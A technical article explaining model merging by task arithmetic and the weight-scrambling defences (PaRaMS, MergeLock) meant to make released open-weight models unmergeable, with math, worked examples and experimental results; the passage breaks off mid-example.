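# Open-weight models built to resist merging: how the defences work and whether they hold

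## How model merging works and what it means to block it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. People merge models by taking several that descend from one public parent and combining their parameters arithmetically into a single model of the same size, with little or no further training. The merged model often keeps most of what each original model could do. Since 2025, several research groups have proposed ways to publish a model so that it works normally alone but fails when merged. Most of them want to protect intellectual property, and some also hope to keep safety training or licence limits in force after the weights are released.

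### Weights, base models and adapters

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds that are set by training. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights, and a language model has billions. During training, a program repeatedly measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones, as a single number called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Merging is easier to describe if all the weights of a model are written as one long list, $\theta$, and treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss then forms a landscape over this space, which is low where the model works well.

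Most developers start with a base model, a general-purpose public model such as Llama or Qwen for text or CLIP for images, instead of training a large model from scratch. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of the base model and trains only a correction, $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide (Jang, Kim and colleagues, *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, 2026). The running model uses $W_0 + s\,\Delta W$, with the scale $s$ normally set to 1. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, but a correction of rank 16 (the width of $B$) requires training only 131,072 numbers, less than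 1% as many. Developers often publish only this small file, called the adapter, and users add it to their own copy of the base model.

### Merging as arithmetic on weights

The plainest way to merge models is weight averaging: line up the lists and take the mean of each entry. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the idea a more flexible form. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of a model fine-tuned on task $i$ and called the difference a task vector:

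$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

The task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed. To merge $n$ models, they added up the task vectors, multiplied the sum by a number $\lambda$, and put the result back on top of the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i$$

This method is called task arithmetic. Ilharco and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trying values on held-out validation data. With $\lambda = 1/n$, the formula reduces to plain averaging.

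The main test in "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" used CLIP models fine-tuned on eight image-classification tasks, including car models, traffic signs and satellite photographs. Each merged model's accuracy on a task was divided by that of the model fine-tuned for that task alone. Merges of two models kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. Apart from the search for the scaling factor $\lambda$, merging is just addition, so it takes very little compute compared with fine-tuning.

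Ilharco and colleagues also tried the method on models that other people had uploaded. They fine-tuned T5, a text model, on four language tasks, then found 427 compatible checkpoints on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. They tried adding each checkpoint's task vector to their own models and kept whichever helped most on validation data. This raised the average score only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6, but it required nothing from the people who had uploaded the checkpoints. The defences described in the coming sections are meant to stop much the same procedure.

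Later methods keep the sum but change its terms. TIES removes the smallest entries of each task vector, determines whether the task vectors on balance raise or lower each weight, and averages only the entries that agree with that direction. DARE drops a random share of the entries and scales up the rest to compensate, usually to prepare the task vectors for another method. AdaMerging learns the merging coefficients instead of using one fixed $\lambda$. This requires some data, so *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a data-driven method, while TIES, DARE and task arithmetic use only the weights.

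Jang and colleagues write task arithmetic, TIES and DARE as a single operation, $W_0 + \sum_i s_i\,\Delta W_i$, which scales each model's changes, adds them, and applies the total to the base model. Merging therefore depends on two conditions that a developer might disrupt. Each model's changes must still be useful at a scale other than the one used in training, since averaging five models shrinks each contribution to a fifth. The weight at a given position must also play the same role in every model, because the changes are added position by position.

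### Why the average of two good models is often good

Nothing in the arithmetic guarantees a working result. A network's output depends on its weights in a highly non-linear way, and the halfway point between two working models could easily be a broken one. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured when that happens. They trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained both copies to completion on the same data with different random orderings and image distortions. Then they moved along the straight line between the finished copies,

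$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

and recorded the error at 30 evenly spaced points. The highest error on the line, minus the mean error of its two ends, is the error barrier. Where the barrier is close to zero (they allowed 2%), the two networks are linearly mode-connected.

Copies that split at random initialisation failed this test for every network except the smallest, and error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. Sharing the first 3% of training before the split was enough for copies of ResNet-20, a small classifier, to pass, while the larger ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, needed 20%.

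Fine-tuned models diverge only after pretraining, far later than the two copies in Frankle and colleagues' experiment. This is the usual reason for expecting fine-tuned models to sit in one loss basin, a connected region of weight space where loss stays low. But the experiment doesn't establish this for the models people want to merge, because it trained both copies on the same data and those models have learned different tasks.

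Newer measurements on language models partly close that gap. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained LoRA adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety on three sizes of Qwen 3.5, from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. They deliberately overtrained the adapters, for up to five times the number of steps at which each did best on validation data. The average loss barrier between pairs of adapters grew with training but stayed below 0.35 throughout, and they conclude that the adapters' low rank keeps them inside the base model's basin. They tested one model family and one training recipe, so full fine-tuning may behave differently. Their accuracy figures also show that a shared basin is not enough for a good merge. Plain averaging of the most overtrained adapters lost 14 to 23 percentage points on average, while TIES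 did best with adapters trained past their individual optimum.

Distance is part of the explanation. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give a standard bound on how much worse than its two ingredients an averaged model can be:

$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{8}\,\lVert \theta_1-\theta_2 \rVert^2$$

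Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\beta$ is an upper limit on its curvature. Fine-tuning moves a model only a short way from its base, so two models with the same base lie close together and the right-hand side stays small. Doubling the distance between them quadruples the damage the bound allows.

The bound guarantees that models close together merge well, but distant models can merge well too, for instance when they lie along the same long, flat valley in the loss landscape. A defender who pushes a protected model away from its siblings therefore removes the guarantee, but still needs an experiment to show that the merge fails.

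The other part of the explanation concerns the order of the neurons within a layer, which is arbitrary, and most of the defences grew out of it. For example, a network might have one input, one output and two hidden neurons, each of which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. If the neurons have incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −1, the output always equals the input. Swapping the two neurons changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1, but the output still equals the input. Averaging the two networks entry by entry makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input, even though both originals computed the same function.

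In matrix form, let $W_1$ hold the weights into a hidden layer and $W_2$ the weights out of it, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which does nothing except reorder. Then the change

$$W_1 \mapsto P W_1, \qquad W_2 \mapsto W_2 P^{\top}$$

leaves the network's output exactly as it was (any bias terms in the layer need the same reordering). It is the simplest example of a function-preserving transformation, a change to the weights that leaves every output the same. Song and Zheng count the possibilities: a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons has $(n!)^L$ such rearrangements, all identical in behaviour and scattered across weight space.

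Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these rearrangements account for most of the barriers between independently trained networks. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) restates the conjecture as a claim that, with high probability, one of two such networks can be reordered to bring the barrier between them close to zero. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) built three algorithms that search for this reordering. Each keeps one network fixed and permutes the units of the other to match it, without changing what the permuted network computes. With these algorithms, they joined two ResNets independently trained on the CIFAR-10 image set with no barrier, the first such case they knew of. They also reported a counterexample, so reordering strongly tends to leave a single basin but does not always do so. *Model Merging* (2026)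 still calls the symmetry a primary obstacle to linear connectivity between networks trained from separate random starts.

A shared base model avoids the difficulty because all the fine-tuned copies start with the same neurons in the same places. According to Song and Zheng, pretraining also gives each neuron a role that fine-tuning only modifies.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) studied vision-language models and concluded that the crucial factor in task arithmetic is weight disentanglement, meaning roughly that each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on its own task's inputs. Ilharco and colleagues had already found that task vectors from different tasks are nearly at right angles to one another, and guessed that this limits interference. Disentanglement is compatible with the basin account, since it explains why a merged model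 keeps several skills at once, while a shared basin explains why the model does not break down. The basin account matters most for what follows because the first defences start from it.

Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, reason that if merging works because models with the same base share a basin, then a model moved to a distant basin should not merge, even though it came from that base. Function-preserving transformations can move it there without changing its behaviour. They call their defence PaRaMS and describe it as the first proactive one. Wang and colleagues use the same picture of two basins for their defence, MergeLock.

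### The defender, the free-rider and the two conditions

The PaRaMS paper also set out the contest in a form that later work took over with small changes. A defender fine-tunes a public base model on specialised data and publishes the weights, typically to show off the model's abilities. A free-rider downloads them. The free-rider also holds the base model $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ and another model fine-tuned from it, $\theta_{\text{fr}}$, and wants a merged model that does well on both tasks. Before release the defender may alter the weights with some function $\eta$, and the alteration has to satisfy two conditions:

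$$f(x,\eta(\theta_{\text{def}})) = f(x,\theta_{\text{def}}) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

$$\mathrm{Perf}\big(\mathcal{M}(\theta_{\text{pre}},\eta(\theta_{\text{def}}),\theta_{\text{fr}}),\,\mathcal{T}_{\text{def}}\big) \;\ll\; \mathrm{Perf}\big(\mathcal{M}(\theta_{\text{pre}},\theta_{\text{def}},\theta_{\text{fr}}),\,\mathcal{T}_{\text{def}}\big)$$

In these formulas, $f$ is the model's output, $\mathcal{M}$ is the merging method, and $\mathrm{Perf}$ is the score (usually accuracy) on the defender's task $\mathcal{T}_{\text{def}}$. The protected model must behave exactly like the original when it runs alone. A merge that includes it must do far worse on the defender's task than the same merge with the original.

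The inequality does not specify how much worse the merged model must perform for the defence to succeed. A sensible yardstick is the base model's accuracy, since the free-rider already has that model. In experiments by Ilharco and colleagues, one version of CLIP averaged 48.3% on the eight tasks before fine-tuning and 90.2% after. A merged model that scores 48% therefore gives the free-rider no improvement, while one that scores 75% still keeps most of the copied skill despite a considerable drop in accuracy.

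The papers also differ in how strictly they define the conditions. Wang and colleagues state them in terms of average loss, although MergeLock leaves the model's outputs unchanged. They want the merged model to fail on every task, including the free-rider's own. Jang and colleagues cannot guarantee identical outputs because their defence acts during fine-tuning, before there is a finished model to preserve. They instead require the protected adapter to have a low loss on its own, and compare its merges with those of an unprotected adapter that performs about as well alone.

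Each side works with limited knowledge. The defender can change only their own weights, and *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) stresses that they cannot foresee the other model, the merging method or the tasks the free-rider cares about. Wei, Yu and Sakuma let the defender assume only that both models have the same base, since otherwise the merge would fail anyway. The free-rider sees every weight of the released model. In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026), which is written from the attacker's side, the free-rider does not know whether the model carries a defence or which one, and succeeds by recovering from the protected weights a version that merges as well as the original would have. Not knowing whether there is a defence probably matters little in practice, since a merge that collapses is a fairly strong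 sign of one.

Having the base model could matter much more, because the algorithms in *Git Re-Basin* need a reference to align to, and the base model is a public copy of the weights in their original order.

Wei, Yu and Sakuma's most important assumption is that the free-rider has too little computing power for full retraining or for distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. All their claims for the defence depend on that limit. They claim that it blocks merging, which needs little computing power, and that the ways around the defence either fail or need more computing power than the free-rider has. They do not claim that nobody can extract the capability.

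The assumption is plausible for a hobbyist with one graphics card, but much less so for a company that would otherwise have paid for the fine-tuning itself. It is also in some tension with the rest of the threat model, in which the free-rider already has a fine-tuned model of their own. They may have downloaded it, as Ilharco and colleagues downloaded theirs. But if they trained it, they can afford at least one fine-tuning run, and a defence that one more such run could undo would not delay them for long.

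### Why developers might want unmergeable weights

The most commonly cited reason to block merging is to stop others from copying a model's capabilities. In Wei, Yu and Sakuma's example, a company publishes a fine-tuned model under licence terms, and a free-rider ignores the terms, merges the model into their own and offers the result as an independent product. The free-rider gets the capability without paying for the data and training that produced it, because merging only requires adding weights together.

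Merging also blends the weights of several models, which makes it hard to attribute any of them to a source. Watermarks and fingerprints can help an owner recognise a merged model afterwards, but they don't prevent the merge. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could merge a maliciously trained model with another model to extract personal information from the other model's training data.

The reason for blocking merging that is closest to AI safety is what Jang and colleagues call a "governance gap". Once weights are public, users can combine them into models that escape the safety training or licences of the originals. Some evidence suggests that merging weakens safety training even when nobody intends it to. Kozodoi and colleagues merged five adapters, one of them trained on safety data, and tested the merged models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. With plain averaging, the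 4-billion-parameter model never refused more than 25.5% of the requests, however long the adapters had been trained. With TIES, the refusal rate reached 68.5%. How much of the safety training survives therefore depends heavily on the merging method, which the developer of the safety adapter does not control.

Developers also sometimes drop licence restrictions when they build on a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires that anyone who receives a derivative also receive the terms. Developers who replaced it most often chose Apache-2.0 or MIT, which impose no such limits. This is good evidence that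 people disregard upstream terms, but weak evidence about merging in particular, because the study found merges far rarer than other kinds of derivative.

It is hard to say how rare merged models are. The PaRaMS paper put the number on Hugging Face at nearly 30,000. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, counted 14,455 on 3 February 2026, about 2% of a network of 685,139 models that also held 270,177 adapters and 243,502 fine-tuned models. Their count could be lower without any decline in merging, because their network covers only models whose metadata names a parent, and they could extract a usable parent for only 750,495 of the 2,556,240 records they collected. The "merged" label is also applied loosely. It covers Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, whose listed parents include an image encoder and a language model, which cannot be averaged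 weight by weight. The number of openly declared merges is probably in the low tens of thousands. Counts of this kind cannot measure unauthorised merging, because a free-rider hiding a merge would leave the parent field blank.

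## Reordering neurons and rescaling attention heads

Wei and colleagues presented PaRaMS ("parameter rearrangement and random multi-head scaling") at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025. The defender fine-tunes a model as usual. Just before release, a program reorders the neurons in some layers and multiplies the weights in others by random factors, so that the changes cancel when the model runs alone. This takes no further training. On a workstation with one graphics card, Wei and colleagues needed 57 seconds to protect ViT-B/32, a small CLIP image model, and 173 seconds for the larger ViT-L/14. Fine-tuning the same models took 2.6 and 7.8 hours.

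PaRaMS is designed for transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models and many image models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The attention part lets every position in the input (a fragment of a word, or a patch of an image) draw information from the other positions. The feed-forward part, a small two-layer network, then processes each position separately. PaRaMS reorders the neurons of the feed-forward part and rescales the weights of the attention part.

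### Why a reordered network gives the same output

The feed-forward part computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Each hidden neuron has one row in $W_1$ and one column in $W_2$. The activation $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. PaRaMS uses the reordering introduced in the previous section, so it picks a permutation matrix $P$ and releases

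$$W_1' = P W_1, \qquad b_1' = P b_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 P^{\top}$$

Substituting these into the formula gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
W_2'\,\sigma(W_1' x + b_1') + b_2 &= W_2 P^{\top}\sigma\big(P(W_1 x + b_1)\big) + b_2 \\
&= W_2 P^{\top} P\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 \\
&= W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line holds because $P^{\top}$ reverses the reordering, so $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. Only the step from the first line to the second depends on the activation, because it moves $P$ outside $\sigma$. An element-wise activation applies the same function to each number separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result.

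A transformation that mixes neurons doesn't have this property. Suppose two hidden neurons hold 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. Replacing the pair with its sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, gives 0 and $\sqrt{2}$. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so undoing the mixture gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Wang and colleagues conclude that activations limit a defender to discrete changes such as permutations. That is slightly too strict for ReLU, which also allows positive scaling, but it holds for smoother activations such as GELU, which many transformers use.

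A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is enough to show how this ruins a merge. Let the base model have

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = (1,\,-1),$$

with ReLU in between, and suppose that fine-tuning changes only the first row of $W_1$, to (1.2, 0). For the input (3, 1), the hidden neurons of the fine-tuned model hold 3.6 and 1, so the output is 3.6 − 1 = 2.6. Swapping the two neurons turns the rows of $W_1$ into (0, 1) and (1.2, 0), and $W_2$ into (−1, 1). The hidden neurons now hold 1 and 3.6, and the output is still −1 + 3.6 = 2.6.

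Next, we average each version with the base model, which stands in for a free-rider's model that barely differs from it. The average with the unswapped version has a first row of (1.1, 0) and gives 3.3 − 1 = 2.3, halfway between the base model's 2 and the fine-tuned model's 2.6. With the swapped version, the second-layer weights average to (0, 0), so the merged network gives 0 for every input. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the weights rarely cancel this neatly, but each merged neuron is still a blend of two unrelated ones and no longer does what either did.

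### Choosing the order furthest from the base

Any $P$ leaves the outputs unchanged, so the defender is free to choose the one that does most damage to a merge. Wei and colleagues choose the order that puts the protected feed-forward weights as far as possible from those of the base model:

$$\max_{P}\;\big\lVert \theta_{\text{pre}}^{\text{MLP}} - P(\theta_{\text{def}}^{\text{MLP}})\big\rVert^2$$

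Here $P(\cdot)$ reorders all the feed-forward weights as above. This squared distance is the sum of the squared lengths of the two lists of weights, minus twice their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries). Reordering a list doesn't change its length, so only the inner product depends on $P$, and the distance is largest when the inner product is smallest.

For each layer, the defender therefore computes a similarity score between every neuron of the base model and every neuron of the fine-tuned model, using their incoming and outgoing weights. Finding the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total score is a linear assignment problem. A layer of ViT-B/32 has 3,072 hidden neurons, which gives about 9.4 million scores and far too many possible pairings to try one by one, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing exactly. PaRaMS takes this method from *Git Re-Basin*,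 which used it to bring two networks closer together, and reverses the sign of the objective.

It is not clear how much the optimisation helps. A random shuffle would also pair almost every neuron with an unrelated one, and Wei and colleagues didn't include a random order in their ablation study, which tests the defence with parts of it switched off. The base model is also public, so a free-rider can attack the defence by solving the same optimisation problem with the sign reversed. Wei and colleagues tried this attack and proposed a variant that makes it harder by setting a random tenth of the weights to zero.

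### Scaling queries against keys

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head turns every position of the input into three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position 5 should take from position 2, the head multiplies the query of position 5 by the key of position 2, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into shares that sum to one. The head then blends the values in those proportions, and an output matrix $W_O$ passes the result on:

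$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V\,W_O$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query. PaRaMS draws random numbers from a range that the defender sets and puts them on the diagonals of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, with fresh ones for every head. It then makes four replacements:

$$Q \mapsto QA, \qquad K \mapsto KA^{-1}, \qquad V \mapsto VB, \qquad W_O \mapsto B^{-1}W_O$$

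The scores stay the same because $QA\,(KA^{-1})^{\top} = QAA^{-1}K^{\top} = QK^{\top}$, and $B$ cancels against $B^{-1}$ in the same way. In the released file, the defender multiplies the weights and biases that produce each query entry by some factor and divides those for the matching key entry by the same factor. (The preprint puts $A$ to the left of $Q$, where it would not cancel. The conference supplement by Wei and colleagues uses the order given here.) Scaling is possible because there is no non-linear operation between the queries and the keys, and softmax acts only on their product.

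If a query is the single number 2 and a key is 3, their product is 6. Multiplying the query by 10 and dividing the key by 10 gives 20 and 0.3, and the product is still 6. Averaging the two versions gives a query of 11 and a key of 1.65, whose product is 18.15, about three times too large. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so tripling them can shift nearly all of a head's attention to one position.

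The damage depends heavily on the factor $c$. Averaging multiplies the product by $(2 + c + 1/c)/4$, which is 3.025 for $c = 10$ but only 1.125 for $c = 2$. A defender who draws factors close to 1 would therefore barely disturb a merge.

Wang and colleagues measured how far PaRaMS moves the attention weights of a CLIP model fine-tuned to recognise scenes. Fine-tuning alone had moved the query and key weights an average of 0.3 from the base model, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. After PaRaMS, the distance was 20.1. Most of the protected task vector therefore comes from the scrambling, and only a small part from what the model learned.

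### Merging protected image classifiers

The largest set of experiments by Wei and colleagues used CLIP models fine-tuned on seven image-classification tasks: cars, aerial photographs, satellite images, house numbers, traffic signs, handwritten digits and textures. For every pair of tasks, they protected one ViT-B/32 model, merged it with the unprotected model for the other task using task arithmetic with $\lambda = 0.8$, and measured accuracy on both tasks. Without protection, merging the models for cars (trained on the Cars dataset) and aerial photographs (RESISC45) gave 70.29% accuracy on cars and 94.24% on aerial photographs. When the car model was protected, accuracy fell to 0.51% and 2.13%.

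Random guessing would score about 0.51% on Cars, which has 196 classes, and 2.2% on RESISC45, which has 45. Accuracy fell nearly as far for the other pairs, with every task losing at least 65 percentage points. The defence easily passes the test proposed earlier, because the merged model does worse than the base model the free-rider already has. The merged model also loses the free-rider's own skill, although the free-rider never scrambled their own weights.

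The task arithmetic formula helps explain why. Let $\hat\theta_{\text{def}}$ be the protected weights and $\tau_{\text{fr}}$ the free-rider's task vector. Then the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,\hat\theta_{\text{def}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{fr}}$$

An unprotected model has its neurons in the same order as the base model, so the first two terms add up to a working network close to the base. With a protected model, they add up to a blend of two networks whose neurons are in different orders, so the free-rider's small task vector is added to a network that no longer works.

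The same formula suggests an exception at $\lambda = 1$, where the base model drops out and leaves the complete protected model plus a small change in the wrong places. Such a merge would probably keep most of the defender's skill and gain nothing on the free-rider's task. That would violate the condition that merging must ruin the defender's task, but the free-rider would get little beyond the model they had already downloaded. Wei and colleagues tested coefficients from 0.3 to 0.8. With the satellite-image model protected, merged accuracy stayed below 25% throughout this range, while unprotected merges always scored above 60%.

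They also merged two to seven models at once with $\lambda = 0.3$, protecting only the handwritten-digit model. Without protection, average accuracy on ViT-B/32 fell from about 85% with two models to 63% with seven. Protecting that one model lowered it to around 6 or 7%, regardless of how many models were merged.

The defence held up equally well against other merging methods. Wei and colleagues repeated the pairwise tests with plain weight averaging, TIES and AdaMerging, and combined each method with DARE as well. For the car and aerial-photograph models, accuracy in per cent was:

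| Merging method | Unprotected: Cars / RESISC45 | Protected: Cars / RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.29 / 94.24 | 0.51 / 2.13 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 69.93 / 93.95 | 0.52 / 2.84 |
| Weight averaging | 73.20 / 92.87 | 0.46 / 2.68 |
| Weight averaging with DARE | 73.34 / 92.97 | 0.42 / 2.21 |
| TIES | 75.96 / 93.35 | 0.53 / 2.11 |
| TIES with DARE | 75.76 / 90.84 | 0.57 / 2.40 |
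| AdaMerging | 74.01 / 90.67 | 0.61 / 2.52 |
| AdaMerging with DARE | 73.85 / 90.41 | 0.51 / 1.87 |

These eight methods are less independent than they might seem, because they all add up weight changes position by position. DARE doesn't move the entries it keeps. In TIES, the protected model's oversized task vector probably decides the direction of most weight changes. Only AdaMerging might have detected the problem, because it tunes its coefficients on unlabelled images. However, it tunes them by the entropy of the model's answers, which is low when the model is confident, even if the model is broken.

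Some of the repeated scores suggest that the merged models do break down in this way. When the protected handwritten-digit model was merged with each of its six partners using TIES, the score was exactly 9.82% every time. Of the 10,000 images in the test set, 982 show a four, so the merged models were probably answering "four" for every image.

Wei and colleagues tested the two halves of the defence, reordering and scaling, separately and together on a ViT-L/14 car model, merging each protected version with the other six models. Average accuracy after merging was 5.90% with reordering alone, 10.92% with scaling alone and 4.99% with both. Either half was enough to ruin these merges, though scaling did somewhat less damage.

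Wei and colleagues also compared each layer's output in the merged model with the average of the two original models' outputs at that layer. These are similar when a merge succeeds. For ViT-L/14 models trained on aerial photographs and cars, they were much less similar when one of the models was protected. The researchers take this as confirmation that the protected model has left the shared basin. The evidence is indirect because they did not measure the loss along the line between the two models, but the accuracy figures support the same conclusion.

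Two other groups have repeated the basic experiment while developing rival defences or attacks. Wang and colleagues merged pairs of ViT-B/32 models from eight tasks, and PaRaMS reduced average accuracy from 78–91% to 5–15%, depending on which model they protected. In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, the average score on the protected task fell from 67.23% to 5.49% for ViT-B/32 and from 84.58% to 6.05% for ViT-L/14. Both groups had a reason to look for weaknesses in PaRaMS and their results agree, so its effect on an ordinary merge is about as well established as anything in this field. These figures don't cover free-riders who first try to undo the scrambling, or who copy the skill by distillation instead.

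### Image generators and language models

For image generation, Wei and colleagues downloaded fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public text-to-image model, from Hugging Face and merged them by task arithmetic. They generated 1,000 images for each of two prompts and used CLIP to score how well the images matched their prompts. Unprotected merges scored 0.34 on both prompts, about the same as the original models. Protected merges scored 0.13 and 0.08, and the images were almost pure noise.

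Used alone, the protected model scored slightly higher than the original, with 0.3306 against 0.3286 on one prompt and 0.3428 against 0.3335 on the other. The two models compute the same function and should produce identical images from the same random noise, so the two batches presumably started from different noise. Two prompts are a small sample, but *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, which proposes a competing defence, also reports that PaRaMS often makes merged image generators produce noise. It rates PaRaMS as more disruptive to these models than its own defence.

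The language experiments used Llama 2, fine-tuned to classify short texts in two datasets, Emotion and Twitter. Wei and colleagues merged each classifier with a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They ran the test once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA adapters. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Classifier | Emotion | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Used alone | 99.8 | 99.7 |
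| Full fine-tuning, merged without protection | 97.6 | 95.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, merged with protection | 21.4 | 35.8 |
| Adapter, merged without protection | 96.1 | 95.2 |
| Adapter, merged with protection | 52.7 | 61.2 |

Both halves of the defence need adjusting for Llama 2. Its feed-forward layers multiply two sets of hidden values together, and Wang and colleagues cite such gated layers as one reason it is hard to design one transformation for every model. A permutation still works if it reorders both sets in the same way. Llama 2 also rotates pairs of query and key entries by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. Scaling therefore cancels exactly only if both entries in a pair get the same factor, but the published algorithm draws each factor independently.

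Classifying short texts is easy for a language model, and most people who merge language models want them to write. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* tests text generation by merging Qwen2-7B models fine-tuned for instruction following, mathematics and programming. With PaRaMS, the score on mathematics problems fell from 66.79 to 1.74, and the score on programming fell from 51.48 to 1.17. The defence therefore also works on a 7-billion-parameter model that generates text, as long as the developer releases the full weights.

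### Why adapters are harder to protect

The Llama 2 adapters kept far more of their accuracy after merging. Wei and colleagues explain this by the fact that they could apply only the scaling half of PaRaMS. An adapter file contains a correction $\Delta W = BA$ to base weights that the user already has (this $A$ and $B$ are the two LoRA matrices, not the scaling matrices above). To reorder the neurons of a layer, the defender would have to reorder the base weights as well, and those are not in the file. But an adapter is itself a product of two matrices, so the defender can scale one against the other with a diagonal matrix $D$:

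$$(BD)(D^{-1}A) = BA$$

That can't be the whole explanation, because scaling alone brought the ViT-L/14 merges down to 10.92%. Merging probably does less damage when the developer releases an adapter, because the base weights stay intact, whereas PaRaMS scrambles the entire network when the developer releases full weights. A bad merge then spoils only the adapter's small correction to the base weights, so the merged model can still do whatever Llama 2 could already do. Wei and colleagues don't report how well the unmodified Llama 2 classifies these texts, so it is hard to tell whether 52.7% still includes some of the copied skill.

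A more serious problem is that the scaling affects only a free-rider who merges the two matrices separately. Many merging tools multiply them first and then add up the resulting corrections, which is also how Jang and colleagues describe merging. The scaling cancels out in that multiplication, just as 2 × 3 and 20 × 0.3 both equal 6. The merge then gives the same result as it would with an unprotected adapter, even if the free-rider doesn't know about the defence.

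## Mixing attention weights with secret matrices and altering the feed-forward layers

PaRaMS rescales the entries of queries and keys one by one without mixing them, which is only a small part of what attention allows a defender to do. MergeLock, which Wang and colleagues released in September 2025, does mix them. It multiplies each head's queries by a random matrix and the keys by that matrix's inverse, treats the values and output weights the same way, and leaves the feed-forward layers alone.

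### Why attention allows any invertible matrix

A matrix is invertible if some other matrix undoes it. Let $A$ and $B$ be invertible matrices with as many rows and columns as a query has entries. MergeLock makes four replacements in every head:

$$Q \mapsto QA, \qquad K \mapsto KA^{-\top}, \qquad V \mapsto VB, \qquad W_O \mapsto B^{-1}W_O$$

Here $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $A$ with rows and columns exchanged. The attention scores stay the same because

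$$QA\,(KA^{-\top})^{\top} = QAA^{-1}K^{\top} = QK^{\top}$$

$B$ cancels against $B^{-1}$. Softmax comes between the queries and the values, but it only settles how much of each position goes into the blend. $B$ mixes the numbers within one position, so it makes no difference whether the mixing happens before or after the blending. (The preprint omits the exchange of rows and columns for the key bias and the output matrix. Jang and colleagues give the pairing correctly.)

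The activation in a feed-forward layer prevents such mixing, as the previous section showed, so Wang and colleagues consider attention the better place for a defence. They add that attention is much the same in every transformer, while feed-forward layers may be gated or may send each token to only a few of many separate networks. Attention also gives the defender more numbers to choose. For a head with 64 entries per query, PaRaMS picks 64 scaling factors for the queries and keys, whereas a full matrix has 4,096 entries.

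A head with two entries per query is enough to show the effect on a merge. Suppose a query is (1, 2) and two positions have the keys (3, 1) and (−2, 4). The scores are 5 and 6, and softmax turns them into shares of 27% and 73% (ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d}$). Now let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

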